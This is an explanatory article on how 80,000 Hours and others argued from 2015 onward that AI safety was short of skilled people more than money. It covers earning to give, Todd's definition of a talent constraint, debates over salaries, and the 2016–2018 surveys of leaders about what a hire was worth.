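# The talent-bottleneck argument and career advice on AI safety, 2015–2026

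## Background: AI safety, effective altruism and the organisations that give career advice

AI safety is technical research, policy work and supporting work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2015 career advisers, above all the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, have argued that the field lacks skilled people more than it lacks money, and that capable people should therefore work in it. The claim of a shortage is hard to check because employers can badly need experienced researchers while turning new graduates away.

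### What people in AI safety do

Technical researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours places most of this work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models and spend much of their time programming. They might test whether a model will deceive its user, or study its inner workings to find out why it gave a particular answer. Theorists reason mathematically about systems that do not exist yet, looking for properties that a safe system would have and trying to prove things about them. There are fewer jobs for theorists. The employers are AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, universities, and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that only around 300 people were doing technical work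 on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

Seniority matters as much as subject. A research lead, who usually has a PhD, proposes projects, sets the direction and manages a team. A contributor carries out the research and may be a strong software engineer with no background in machine learning. 80,000 Hours says newcomers find it hard to get jobs because there is a shortage of managers, so a claim that the field "needs people" doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers will easily find work.

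Policy people work on the rules and institutions around AI. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* divides this work into government work, policy research, jobs in industry, advocacy and lobbying, outside auditing, and international coordination. Someone in the field might work in a ministry drafting a reporting rule for AI developers, or write papers at the RAND Corporation or the Centre for the Governance of AI, two of the employers that 80,000 Hours lists in *AI policy and strategy research*.

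A trained model is a file that people can copy, so AI companies also need security specialists to protect it from thieves and hostile governments. Operations staff hire people, keep the accounts and do other work that allows everyone else to do their jobs. *Which careers help the most people?*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, describes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who moved into research management after a PhD in comparative genomics. He kept the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford running while its funding grew quickly, led the effort to start a second group in Cambridge, and at one point managed both.

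Grantmakers decide which of these people and projects get philanthropic money. They read proposals, but they also look for founders at conferences, question people who have worked with an applicant, and decide what conditions to attach to a grant, as 80,000 Hours explains in *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Donors gave AI safety around $9 million in 2017, and in 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million.

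### Effective altruism and 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a social movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others as much as possible, and to act on the answer. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities but make no commitment about their careers.

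MacAskill and Benjamin Todd began thinking about career choice partly because, by 80,000 Hours' own account, they were about to graduate from Oxford and did not know what to do next. In February 2011 they gave a lecture on their early ideas, and to their surprise several people in the audience decided to change their career plans completely. Several also asked them to start an organisation. They started one part-time that year and hired a full-time team in 2012. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the project was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so. The name 80,000 Hours refers to the length of a working life, calculated as 40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours.

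Everything 80,000 Hours offers is free. It publishes articles on problems and careers, a podcast of long interviews and a job board, and its advisers talk to people one to one. By early 2026 it counted over 10 million website readers and over 7,500 people advised individually, and over 3,000 people had reported changing their career plans significantly because of it. It uses a stricter measure for headhunting, in which staff suggest candidates directly to employers. In 2024 it recommended candidates for 165 roles, mostly at organisations working on AI safety, and it has so far identified 14 cases in which someone took a role that they probably would not have filled otherwise.

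Other advisers now work alongside 80,000 Hours. Probably Good covers a wider range of causes, High Impact Professionals and Successif help mid-career professionals (Successif with an emphasis on AI), and BlueDot Impact runs courses for people who want to enter AI safety. But the talent-bottleneck argument began with 80,000 Hours, and most of the later dispute has been about what it published.

80,000 Hours is funded by donations. It reports in *Our donors* that it had received about £45 million by January 2026. Over £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The grants are large for an organisation with about 50 staff. Open Philanthropy lists $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025.

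Coefficient Giving funds a large part of the jobs in AI safety and also 80,000 Hours, the best-known source of advice to take them. 80,000 Hours discloses this connection in its guide to grantmaking and on its job-board page for Coefficient, where it advertises the funder's own vacancies, but disclosure does not make the parties independent. If a research group that depends on Coefficient's grants reports that it cannot find staff, and 80,000 Hours repeats the report, readers have still heard from only one network. The argument did not originate with Coefficient's funding, however. 80,000 Hours was already arguing in 2015 that people were scarcer than money, and the first Coefficient donation in its records dates from 2017.

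### How 80,000 Hours compares careers

80,000 Hours compares how much good different jobs do by multiplying three quantities: how pressing the problem is, how much the role lets someone contribute to solving it, and how well the person fits the role. By its reckoning, a person who finds a problem 100 times as pressing and a path that lets them contribute ten times as much multiplies their impact by 1,000.

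How pressing a problem is depends in turn on its scale, its neglectedness and its solvability, the terms that *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses alongside personal fit. Scale is the good that solving the problem would do. Solvability is how much progress extra effort would bring, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into the problem already. One can write the three as a product in which the units in the middle cancel:

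$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Neglectedness, the last term, is a large part of the case for AI safety. One more researcher enlarges a field of 300 by a third of one per cent, but a field of 3,000 by only a thirtieth of one per cent. If the same proportional growth produces the same progress in either field, a newcomer to the smaller one does ten times as much good. This reasoning also weakens the advice as people follow it, because each recruit reduces the value of the next, unless the problem has become more urgent or the next recruit can do something the others cannot.

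80,000 Hours includes personal fit because it thinks the best researchers achieve far more than the median. It suggests that anyone who might be in the top quarter of researchers on a relevant topic should count research among their most impactful options. It admits that these factors are hard to estimate. Because they are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any one of them produces a tenfold error in the answer. Outsiders also usually have very little idea how badly a particular employer needs another person like them.

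A role's value also depends on what would happen if nobody followed the advice. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened because of a choice and what would have happened without it. In *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, 80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person survives with a damaged spine but would have recovered fully if the paramedics had treated them, so the bystander made things worse despite saving a life.

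Replaceability is the degree to which someone nearly as good would have done the job if a given person had not taken it. The glossary Effective Altruism Concepts repeats 80,000 Hours' example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the next applicant would have saved 95 of those patients (an invented figure), the surgeon's own contribution to that hospital is five lives. This is still too simple, because the rejected applicant may operate somewhere else, and the effect of one extra surgeon then spreads through a series of other jobs. Economists try to capture such effects with elasticities, which measure how much employment responds when the supply of workers changes. In 2015, 80,000 Hours decided that it had overemphasised replaceability.

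The idea remained important because the talent-bottleneck argument is largely a claim about replaceability. The person who takes a job adds nearly all of its value if the employer has no other suitable candidate, but much less if other applicants are almost as good, however important the work is.

Career capital is 80,000 Hours' term for the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that can help someone have a bigger impact later. A young accountant who passes the professional exams and saves six months' pay has gained career capital, because a charity may now want to hire them as its finance manager and they can afford to accept. The concept lets an adviser recommend a job that does little good in itself as a step towards one that does more.

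### Earning to give

In its early years, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. This is nearly the opposite of its later recommendation. 80,000 Hours introduced the concept in 2011, and its guide still illustrates it with Jeff and Julia, a couple from Boston. Jeff was a research technician who trained as a software engineer and eventually got a job at Google. In 80,000 Hours' rough comparison for 2012, a Google engineer earned $250,000 and the chief executive of a nonprofit earned $65,000. An engineer who donated half would keep $125,000 to live on and fund the salaries of nearly two chief executives.

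Replaceability made the case look even stronger. MacAskill had written about it in *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, the paper that inspired 80,000 Hours' name. A charity with plenty of good applicants loses little when one of them takes a job at Google instead. Whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated very little, since hardly anyone gives away more than a few per cent of their income. The donor's money is therefore much harder to replace than the charity worker's labour.

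The BBC, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mail* all covered earning to give, and *The New York Times* featured Matt Wage, a Princeton philosophy student who went into quantitative trading and gave away $1 million in his twenties. Many readers came to believe it was 80,000 Hours' top recommendation. Critics objected that some of the best-paid professions do harm, and 80,000 Hours now tells people not to take a seriously harmful job however much they could donate. It cites Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning. It had once featured him on its website as an example of earning to give, and he later went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

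Earning to give works best where good organisations can easily find enthusiastic staff but lack the money to hire them. When applied to AI safety, this premise was the weaker part of the argument. Effective Altruism Concepts describes two invented organisations with ten staff each, both of which want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. Organisation B has under $1 million, which just covers its costs, so it cannot afford to hire the several talented people who have written to it. B's staff cost less than $100,000 each, so a software engineer who gave it $125,000 a year would let it hire one more person. The same donation would do almost nothing for A, which might well prefer to hire the engineer.

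In 2015 80,000 Hours concluded that effective altruism as a whole now seemed shorter of people than of money, and it shifted its emphasis from earning to give to direct work, meaning work on a problem oneself. It now describes earning to give as a baseline that most of its readers can improve on. Jeff Kaufman eventually reached a similar view about his own case. After ten years of earning to give, he took a job at a pandemic-detection project, now SecureBio. He thinks he does far more good there than he would have done by donating to it, because the project seems to him to need people much more than money.

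## 2015: The argument that AI safety lacked people, not money

In July 2015, 80,000 Hours surveyed its staff to correct the impression that it mostly told people to earn to give (80,000 Hours, 2015). It asked what share of altruistic graduates of good universities who were open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15 per cent. A month later Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, put the figure for the whole movement closer to 50 per cent, and perhaps as high as 80. Hurford reckoned that each person doing direct work cost about $50,000 a year, more than the average person earning to give donated, so every direct worker needed at least one donor.

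Benjamin Todd answered in November with 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He thought effective altruists were making a serious mistake by treating doing good mainly as a matter of moving money. The movement had begun by asking where to donate, so it found causes that needed donations. Todd doubted that its founders would have chosen the same causes if they had asked which job would let a talented young person do the most good. For instance, relations between America and China matter a great deal, and a philanthropist can't easily improve them with money, but a young person can join the foreign service.

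At the outset, he limited the claim to people who already believed they could do substantially more good than by sending cash to the world's poorest people. He argued that anyone who thought cash transfers were the best option should regard money as the main constraint, because cash transfers could absorb enormous sums.

### What counts as a talent constraint

Todd compared two ways of adding to a cause: a paid worker with some talent X, or a sum of money equal to that worker's salary. If the worker would create much more progress than the money, the cause is talent constrained with respect to X. Write *Q* for the progress the cause makes in a year, *L* for the number of workers with talent X, *M* for its funding and *w* for the yearly salary. The condition is then

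$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L} \gg w \times \frac{\partial Q}{\partial M}$$

The left side is the marginal product of labour, the progress one more worker adds. The right side is the progress one more dollar adds, multiplied by a salary in dollars. Todd set no threshold for "much more" and said he would welcome further work on the definition.

For economists he restated it in terms of elasticities. The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by one per cent. Todd compared the elasticity for workers with the elasticity for the money that would pay those workers at market rates, which is *wL*:

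$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L} \times \frac{L}{Q} \gg \frac{\partial Q}{\partial M} \times \frac{wL}{Q}$$

In a field of 100 researchers, this inequality holds if adding one researcher would achieve much more than adding funding equal to one researcher's pay. Dividing both sides by *L/Q* gives the first inequality again.

Under this definition, whether an organization is talent constrained depends on whether extra money would let it hire, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a research institute pays researchers $80,000 a year, and one more suitable researcher would produce four useful results a year. The institute has advertised for a year and found nobody, so it would spend an extra $80,000 on computers and conference travel, which would add half a result. The researcher would add eight times as much as the money, so the institute is talent constrained. If three good candidates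 were waiting for a vacancy, the $80,000 would hire one of them and add four results. The money would then add as much as the researcher, and the institute would no longer be talent constrained, even though a researcher would be as productive as before.

Todd suggested measuring the constraint by asking leaders how much extra funding they would trade for a potential hire. In the first version of the example, half a result costs $80,000, so four results are worth $640,000. The director should therefore be indifferent between $640,000 in donations and a researcher who produces four results and whose salary someone else pays. A software engineer who could do that research but instead donates $125,000 a year contributes about a fifth as much as they could. The $640,000 figure doesn't apply to an engineer with no gift for research.

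80,000 Hours had already tried this test on four professors of biomedical research, asking how much annual funding they would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. Todd thought this suggested a talent constraint but acknowledged many complications. One is that the question was about an exceptional researcher, which most readers of career advice are not. Another is that the professors didn't have to give up the money they named. In later surveys, 80,000 Hours asked leaders in effective altruism similar questions.

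### The evidence on AI safety in 2015

AI safety was a tiny field when Todd wrote. Two of its main research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the theory of safe AI, had annual budgets of about $1 million each, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy. In January 2015, Elon Musk had announced a gift of $10 million, about five times those two budgets combined. The money was for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded the year before, to distribute as research grants.

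Todd gave several reasons to think that people were now scarcer than money. Open Philanthropy had added $1 million to Musk's gift, which he understood to be enough to fund the remaining high-quality proposals. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge had raised large academic grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. He also knew of other major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought too few talented people were available.

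Most of this evidence is testimony. Todd did not name the billionaires, and his claim about the academic posts was a prediction, with no count of vacancies or applicants. He had good access to the people concerned, so his testimony deserves some weight, but readers in 2015 could not check it. The organisers and funders of the FLI competition, by contrast, published figures.

The response to the 2015 grant competition suggests that the field did not simply lack people, since many academics were evidently willing to work on AI safety once someone offered to fund them. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals. In July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over three years. About one applicant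 in eight succeeded, and the competition awarded about 7 per cent of the money requested.

Open Philanthropy's view was also less one-sided than Todd's summary suggests. After its staff and Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, reviewed the first round, it concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals if it had only the planned $6 million to give. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to relieve this shortage of money. But it also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's polling of the reviewers, and its contribution was enough to fund every proposal that the panel placed in the strongest group. Another million would therefore have gone to weaker work, which supports Todd's claim if he meant that outstanding researchers were scarce, not that nobody wanted the job.

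Even the scarcity of outstanding proposals may have been partly due to the size of the grants. FLI advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy spoke to several applicants who had considered withdrawing because the grants seemed too small to justify the effort of applying. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets small might partly explain this, as well as why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI models.

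The people who supplied this evidence were also close to one another. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that an analyst involved in the decision had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was a friend of a researcher there who helped run the competition. Five applicants had connections with the same institute. Applicants had also submitted two proposals for MIRI, whose head shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Such ties were probably unavoidable in a field this small, but insiders who told Todd the same thing may have formed the view together.

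Todd mentioned another group of funders, who doubted that anyone could make any progress on AI safety. They wanted someone to show that progress was possible, and he said that earlier demonstrations had led to large increases in funding. Finding the right researcher would therefore also bring in money from these donors.

### Why Todd expected the imbalance to grow

Todd predicted that the balance would shift further towards a shortage of people over the next two to five years. He expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years, because many had only just started work and had very well-paid careers ahead. Open Philanthropy was making grants of several tens of millions of dollars a year and might eventually give away $8 billion. At a 5 per cent return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, so Open Philanthropy would have to give that much each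 year to stop the fund from growing. Spending the capital over 40 years would take another $200 million a year. Members of Giving What We Can had also pledged almost half a billion dollars.

He saw nothing that would increase the supply of workers as much. The people already doing direct work would gain experience and be able to use more money, but he doubted that this could amount to tenfold growth. The money might attract newcomers, but they would need time to learn the skills and earn funders' trust. 80,000 Hours applied the same reasoning to AI in *Is now the time to do something about AI?*, where it expected more investment in safety research to worsen the field's talent shortage.

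Hurford had already questioned the timing. The predicted surge in earning to give had not yet happened, and three times Hurford had tried to raise money for a project and met a potential donor who was surprised that it wasn't already funded. If donors believe that every good project has money, some good projects will go unfunded. The forecast also took the supply of direct workers largely as given, although the article was meant to increase it.

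Todd also gave some reasons, which he called speculative, why people might remain scarcer than money in the longer run. Money is fungible, meaning one donor's dollar is as good as another's, so a funding gap is easy to fill once someone has found it, whereas a trusted team takes years to build. In a footnote he added an argument about principal-agent problems, which arise when someone hires a person with different aims and can't easily monitor the work. If a donor pays computer scientists who don't care about existential risk to study the dangers of AI, they may drift towards whatever interests them or helps their careers. The donor would struggle to prevent this, because the questions are vague and nobody can say from day to day whether the research is going well. Todd concluded that in practice only people who cared deeply about the subject were worth hiring, even if others were talented.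 Once a donor has run out of such people to hire, extra money buys much less.

This footnote shows that the field was short of people who combined rare skills with a commitment that hardly anyone had in 2015. Todd also listed the skills that leaders of effective altruist organisations said they needed, including AI safety research, management and operations, and told readers to add "with an effective altruist mindset" to every item. A capable machine-learning graduate who read the headline could easily have missed the need for that commitment.

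Todd accepted that funding gaps had real advantages as a focus for a movement. Anyone can help fill a funding gap, but only people with the right skills can help fill a talent gap, so good advice on talent gaps has to differ from person to person. Someone who wants to devote 30 per cent of their resources to a cause can donate 30 per cent of their income but can seldom do 30 per cent of a job. Todd argued that effective altruism had been right to start with money and was now ready for the harder task of filling talent gaps.

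Todd said less about measurement. A donor can test a health programme in a randomised trial and expect more money to bring more of the same result, but nobody can do this for a career in AI safety research, because each opening is different and the results may take decades to show. Todd granted that people who insist on strong evidence have a reason to prefer funding gaps, a large concession in a movement distinguished by its demand for evidence. He said he could easily see himself changing his mind on the point.

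He still thought earning to give was promising for people who were an especially good fit for quantitative trading or technology start-ups, who were very unsure which cause to support, or who had been pursuing it for a while and were doing well. But on balance he suspected that too many people were aiming for it.

### Why the answer differed between causes

Todd and Hurford disagreed largely because they had different charities in mind. Hurford's best example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which had two full-time staff and, according to GiveWell, room for about $5 million in further donations. Each staff member therefore created $2.5 million in opportunities to give. One survey put the average donation of people earning to give at $9,500 a year, so it would take 263 donors to fund the opportunities created by one worker. On these figures, 99.6 per cent of people should earn to give.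 When Hurford used a low estimate for GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers, and a higher one for donations, the share fell to 29 per cent.

Todd replied that GiveWell had picked the Against Malaria Foundation because it could use a lot of money without needing many people. Anyone who started from the Future of Humanity Institute would reach the opposite conclusion. He was right, but the same objection applies to his own examples, because what a malaria charity or a philosophy institute needs doesn't show how many members of a whole movement should become donors.

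Even in global health, a capable founder was worth far more than another donor, because GiveWell was ready to recommend any new charity that met its criteria, and a recommendation would have brought the founders tens of millions of dollars. For most other people who cared about global health, donating was still an excellent option. In animal welfare, Todd thought money was scarcer than talent. Jon Bockman of Animal Charity Evaluators had told him that vegan advocacy charities had plenty of enthusiastic volunteers but could not afford to hire them. The exceptions were potential leaders and innovators. Todd added that talent might be scarcer than money for anyone who thought meat substitutes were the best way to end factory farming, because companies and universities could pay for that work.

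An individual could therefore learn very little from a general statement that effective altruism was short of talent. In 2015, someone who cared most about farmed animals and had no particular gift for leadership had good reason to keep earning and donating, even if Todd was entirely right about AI. 80,000 Hours took the same view in 2018 in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, which said that bottlenecks vary by problem area and that global health was significantly shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks was.

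### Would higher pay have ended the shortage?

Economists tend to be suspicious of employers who complain of a labor shortage. If too few engineers apply at $80,000, more will apply at $150,000, some employers will decide they can manage without one, and the shortage will end. In terms of Todd's inequality, if an institute can hire a suitable worker for a salary of *w*, a donation of *w* is worth at least as much as the worker, because the institute can use it to hire one. A talent constraint can exist only where the institute can't hire at *w*, which raises the question of why it doesn't offer more.

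Vipul Naik's *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014) had raised this question more than a year before Todd's article, partly in response to comments from Todd. Naik called an organisation talent constrained if it would give up enough money to hire several people at its current salaries in exchange for one superstar. Naik asked why such an organisation did not offer the superstar the money it was willing to give up.

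Naik considered five explanations. The first was that an organisation might not have the cash, in which case it was short of money and should say so. The second was that suitable people might not exist. Naik found this unconvincing as a complete answer, because people choose where to apply partly by pay, and a superstar who sees modest salaries may never get in touch. If nobody suitable exists anywhere, the employer is wishing for something impossible, although society might still benefit from training more such people. Naik had more sympathy for the third explanation, that effective altruist organisations want staff who would accept low pay, since a demand for a high salary may indicate weaker commitment. The last two were that large pay differences damage morale and that funders irrationally dislike high salaries.

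In reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to found MIRI, ranked morale first, funders second and a real absence of talent third. He wrote that advertising a very high salary causes trouble with colleagues and donors before anyone has applied, while an employer who doesn't advertise one never meets the candidate who would have made the trouble worthwhile. Luke Muehlhauser agreed with the ranking and admitted that as MIRI's chief executive he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries. Looking back, he thought the board had twice been right to be less timid than he was. He still worried that effective altruist donors preferred what he called "martyr-ish salaries".

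These admissions support Naik's objection more than they rebut it. They came from one of the best-known employers in AI safety and suggest that its pay was low partly because its managers and donors felt uncomfortable paying more. But the defenders of the talent-gap idea had better arguments than this.

#### Slow training

Todd wrote that raising salaries would not help AI safety significantly, because the relevant skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. This is plausible in the short run, since higher salaries can't quickly produce more experienced safety researchers if only a few dozen exist. In 2018, 80,000 Hours explained that new funders, especially Open Philanthropy, had entered its priority areas from 2014 and created a sudden demand for certain people that supply could not quickly meet.

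But career advice takes just as long to work as higher pay. A student who read Todd's article in 2015 and started a PhD would have been ready in about 2020, and so would a student attracted by good salaries. Slow training explains why a shortage might last for years, but it is no reason to expect advice to end the shortage sooner than pay would. Higher pay can also attract people who already have most of the skills but use them elsewhere.

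#### A weak response to pay

It is harder to say whether those people would have come. A commenter on Naik's essay asked whether the mathematician Terence Tao would leave his university to work on AI safety for $10 million a year. Muehlhauser answered that researchers need a real interest in the problem, or they will do whatever suits their own curiosity or career. He knew of no star mathematician who wanted to work on the theory of safe AI but was holding out for a high salary, and said that if he found one he would ask donors for the money. His point about interest is Todd's principal-agent argument, which is persuasive for open-ended theoretical research.

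Higher pay may also do little to recruit people who already care about the work. Someone who would take the job at 60 per cent of a market salary would also take it at 90 per cent, so the rise goes to someone the employer would have hired anyway. 80,000 Hours likewise argued in 2018 that a large rise brings only a small gain if potential employees are not strongly motivated by money.

In *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* (2017), one charity reported that varying the pay it offered between $10,000 and $50,000 had not improved its applicants. This is weak evidence. Commenters pointed out that the charity had never advertised the higher pay, so people who might have applied for it didn't know about it. A salary of $50,000 was also a fraction of what a good software engineer could earn, so the result shows little about what would have happened at $150,000.

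More recent observations suggest that pay does matter to people in this field. In a comment on *Offering higher salaries than social sector peers*, a former chief economist of the research organisation IDinsight described a steady movement of the best people from IDinsight and the think tank Rethink Priorities to funders such as GiveWell and Coefficient Giving, and attributed it to the funders' higher salaries. Funders also offer influence and job security, so pay may not be the whole explanation, but these people had already chosen charitable work and are hardly indifferent to income. Within AI safety, *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems are safe. They repeatedly said that organisations in the field failed to offer reasonable pay, funding for two years or more, and roles that would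 impress a later employer. Money can provide all of these, though higher salaries alone cannot.

#### Fairness to existing staff

An employer who raises pay for a newcomer may have to raise it for everyone. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent in order to attract one more person. The eleventh person, it said, effectively costs double the old salary. One can check this with the invented institute from earlier, which pays ten researchers $80,000 each, or $800,000 in all. After the rise it pays eleven researchers $88,000 each, or $968,000. The new researcher has added $168,000 to the bill, which is 2.1 times the old salary. For *n* staff and a proportional rise of *r*, the cost of one more person, counted in old salaries, is

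$$1 + r(n+1)$$

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Naik, showed that the eleventh salary would be expensive even if workers were perfectly rational and selfish, and so didn't care about fairness. An employer and a worker bargain over a salary somewhere between the most the employer would pay and the least the worker would accept. If colleagues learn that the employer has paid one person a high salary, they can hold out for the same.

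The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't support a strong claim of shortage. The institute's director valued another researcher at $640,000 a year, so getting one for $168,000 is a bargain, and the director should raise salaries at once. On these figures, the institute could pay all eleven researchers about $130,000 before the last one hired cost more than the director thought they were worth. The more a leader values a new hire, the less convincing it is to cite the cost of raising everyone else's pay to match.

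The fairness argument is much stronger when higher pay attracts few extra people. If it takes a 50 per cent rise to attract the eleventh researcher, that researcher costs six and a half old salaries, or $520,000. If pay has to double, the cost is twelve old salaries, or $960,000, and the director should leave the post empty. A large shortage can therefore persist under sensible management, but only if most existing staff would also have to get the rise and it would attract hardly anyone from outside. In 2015 nobody had published figures showing that AI safety was in that position.

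#### The difficulty of recognising talent

The most popular reply to Naik came from the pseudonymous Gwern, who suggested that employers are short of people they can reliably identify as talented. An employer will reject many good candidates when one bad hire can do great damage. A high salary makes this worse if it also attracts people who are skilled at appearing talented. Muehlhauser's history at MIRI fits this explanation. MIRI had hired him without executive experience or a relevant technical background. It had also hired Nate Soares, who later succeeded him, when Soares had no research publications and had learned the necessary logic only a few months earlier. Muehlhauser thought other good hires were probably available, but he didn't know how to recognize them.

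Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that other industries have a way round this problem. Banks, consultancies and law firms pay modestly at first and very well later, once they have seen someone work, and most recruits leave along the way. AI safety organisations could have copied this only in part, because their managers often could not tell whether research was good even after seeing it. Shulman's reply explains better than the others how an employer can be desperate for staff and still turn away most applicants. It also implies that a capable newcomer might be unable to get a job through no fault of their own.

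#### What low pay meant for the advice

These replies show that some shortages, particularly of people able to lead open-ended research, would have persisted even after a generous pay rise. They don't show that AI safety had such a shortage in 2015. That would require evidence that an employer had advertised a salary comparable with what candidates could earn elsewhere and still failed to hire. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* recommends comparing an organisation's salaries with those of the open market, other nonprofits and other effective altruist employers. It says higher pay meets resistance because many effective altruists confuse a willingness to work for little with suitability for the job.

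Money can also increase the number of candidates by paying for university seminars, visiting posts and full-time recruiters. An employer will start such programmes only if it expects the funding to last, so the shortage of people that leaders described was probably due in part to a lack of dependable money.

The objection has less force for an individual choosing a career than for a funder. Suppose an engineer at Google earns $250,000, donates half of it and could do the invented institute's research. If the engineer moves there for $80,000, they give up $170,000 in salary but produce four results a year, while their donation paid for fewer than one. This holds whether the institute keeps its pay low for good reasons or out of habit. If it is habit, the institute's donors could have hired the engineer, or someone as good, by offering a better salary, so an engineer who follows the advice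 to take the job bears a cost that the donors could have paid.

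## 2016–2019: Surveys that asked leaders what a hire was worth

In August 2016, 80,000 Hours tried Todd's test on 16 effective altruist organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It asked each one what amount in donations it would have valued as much as its most recent hire. *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reported 12 answers, with an average of $505,000 and a median of $307,000. 80,000 Hours inferred that someone as skilled as these hires should earn to give instead of taking such a job if they could donate more than $500,000 over the few years they would have spent in it.

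In March 2017 it added a correction, because the question had not specified whether the donations were annual or a single payment. The median hire was worth $77,000 a year if leaders meant one payment for about four years of work, and $307,000 a year if they meant an annual sum. The advice for the Google engineer who donates $125,000 a year would be to stay at Google on the first reading and to leave on the second.

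The organisations also rated themselves on a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of funding), and averaged 2.1. Yet their managers spent 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and only 9 per cent on hiring, which is surprising if they were shorter of talent than of money. 80,000 Hours noticed this and suggested that leaders might believe the right candidates did not exist, or might be neglecting recruitment.

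### The answers in 2017, 2018 and 2019

80,000 Hours ran larger surveys in August 2017 and June 2018, mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. In 2017, 38 people answered, 86 per cent of those it approached, and the results covered 17 organisations. In 2018, 37 people answered, about two-thirds of those it approached.

This time the question specified a three-year period. In 2017, leaders said how much money they would have needed to make up for a typical recent hire becoming available, to them or anyone else, three years later. In 2018, they said how much money would compensate them if the hire had to stop working, for them or anyone else, for the next three years. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

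| Recent hire | Year (answers) | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2017 (23) | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior | 2018 (26) | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |
| Senior | 2017 (24) | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior | 2018 (27) | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

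Typical junior hires were research assistants, events organisers, administrators and web developers. Senior hires were mostly directors of operations or research, chief executives and founders. 80,000 Hours described the two years' answers as very similar, but the median for a senior hire tripled while the average fell. A few very large answers pulled the averages up. In 2018, nine of the 27 people who valued a senior hire named $10 million or more.

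Spread over three years, the 2018 medians come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one. By these figures, the engineer who donates $125,000 should clearly prefer a senior job if offered one, but a junior job is only slightly better than staying at Google. The 2017 median for a junior hire comes to about $83,000 a year, and by that figure staying at Google is better.

Leaders also rated how constrained their organisations were by talent and by funding, now on separate scales from 0 to 4. This improved on 2016 because, as 80,000 Hours later pointed out, an organisation can be short of both or neither. The average for talent rose from 2.6 in 2017 to 2.8 in 2018, and the average for funding rose from 1.1 to 1.5. Many organisations reported no severe shortage of either. 80,000 Hours thought this might mean that they were already the right size or that they lacked something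 else, such as management capacity.

A different question produced a much smaller contrast between the value of people and money. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 18 leaders estimated how much more good they would do over three years with twice the funding, or with a pool of applicants twice as good. On average, they expected to do 36 per cent more good with the extra funding and 48 per cent more with the better applicants, so they still valued additional money.

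In 2018, leaders also seemed to want recruits urgently. The median respondent valued one recruit who started immediately as much as two equally able recruits who started two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year. At that rate, someone who will be ready in five years is worth less than a fifth of someone who is ready now, which would be discouraging for a student about to start a PhD. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on this result, partly because some leaders had no use for a second person with the same skills.

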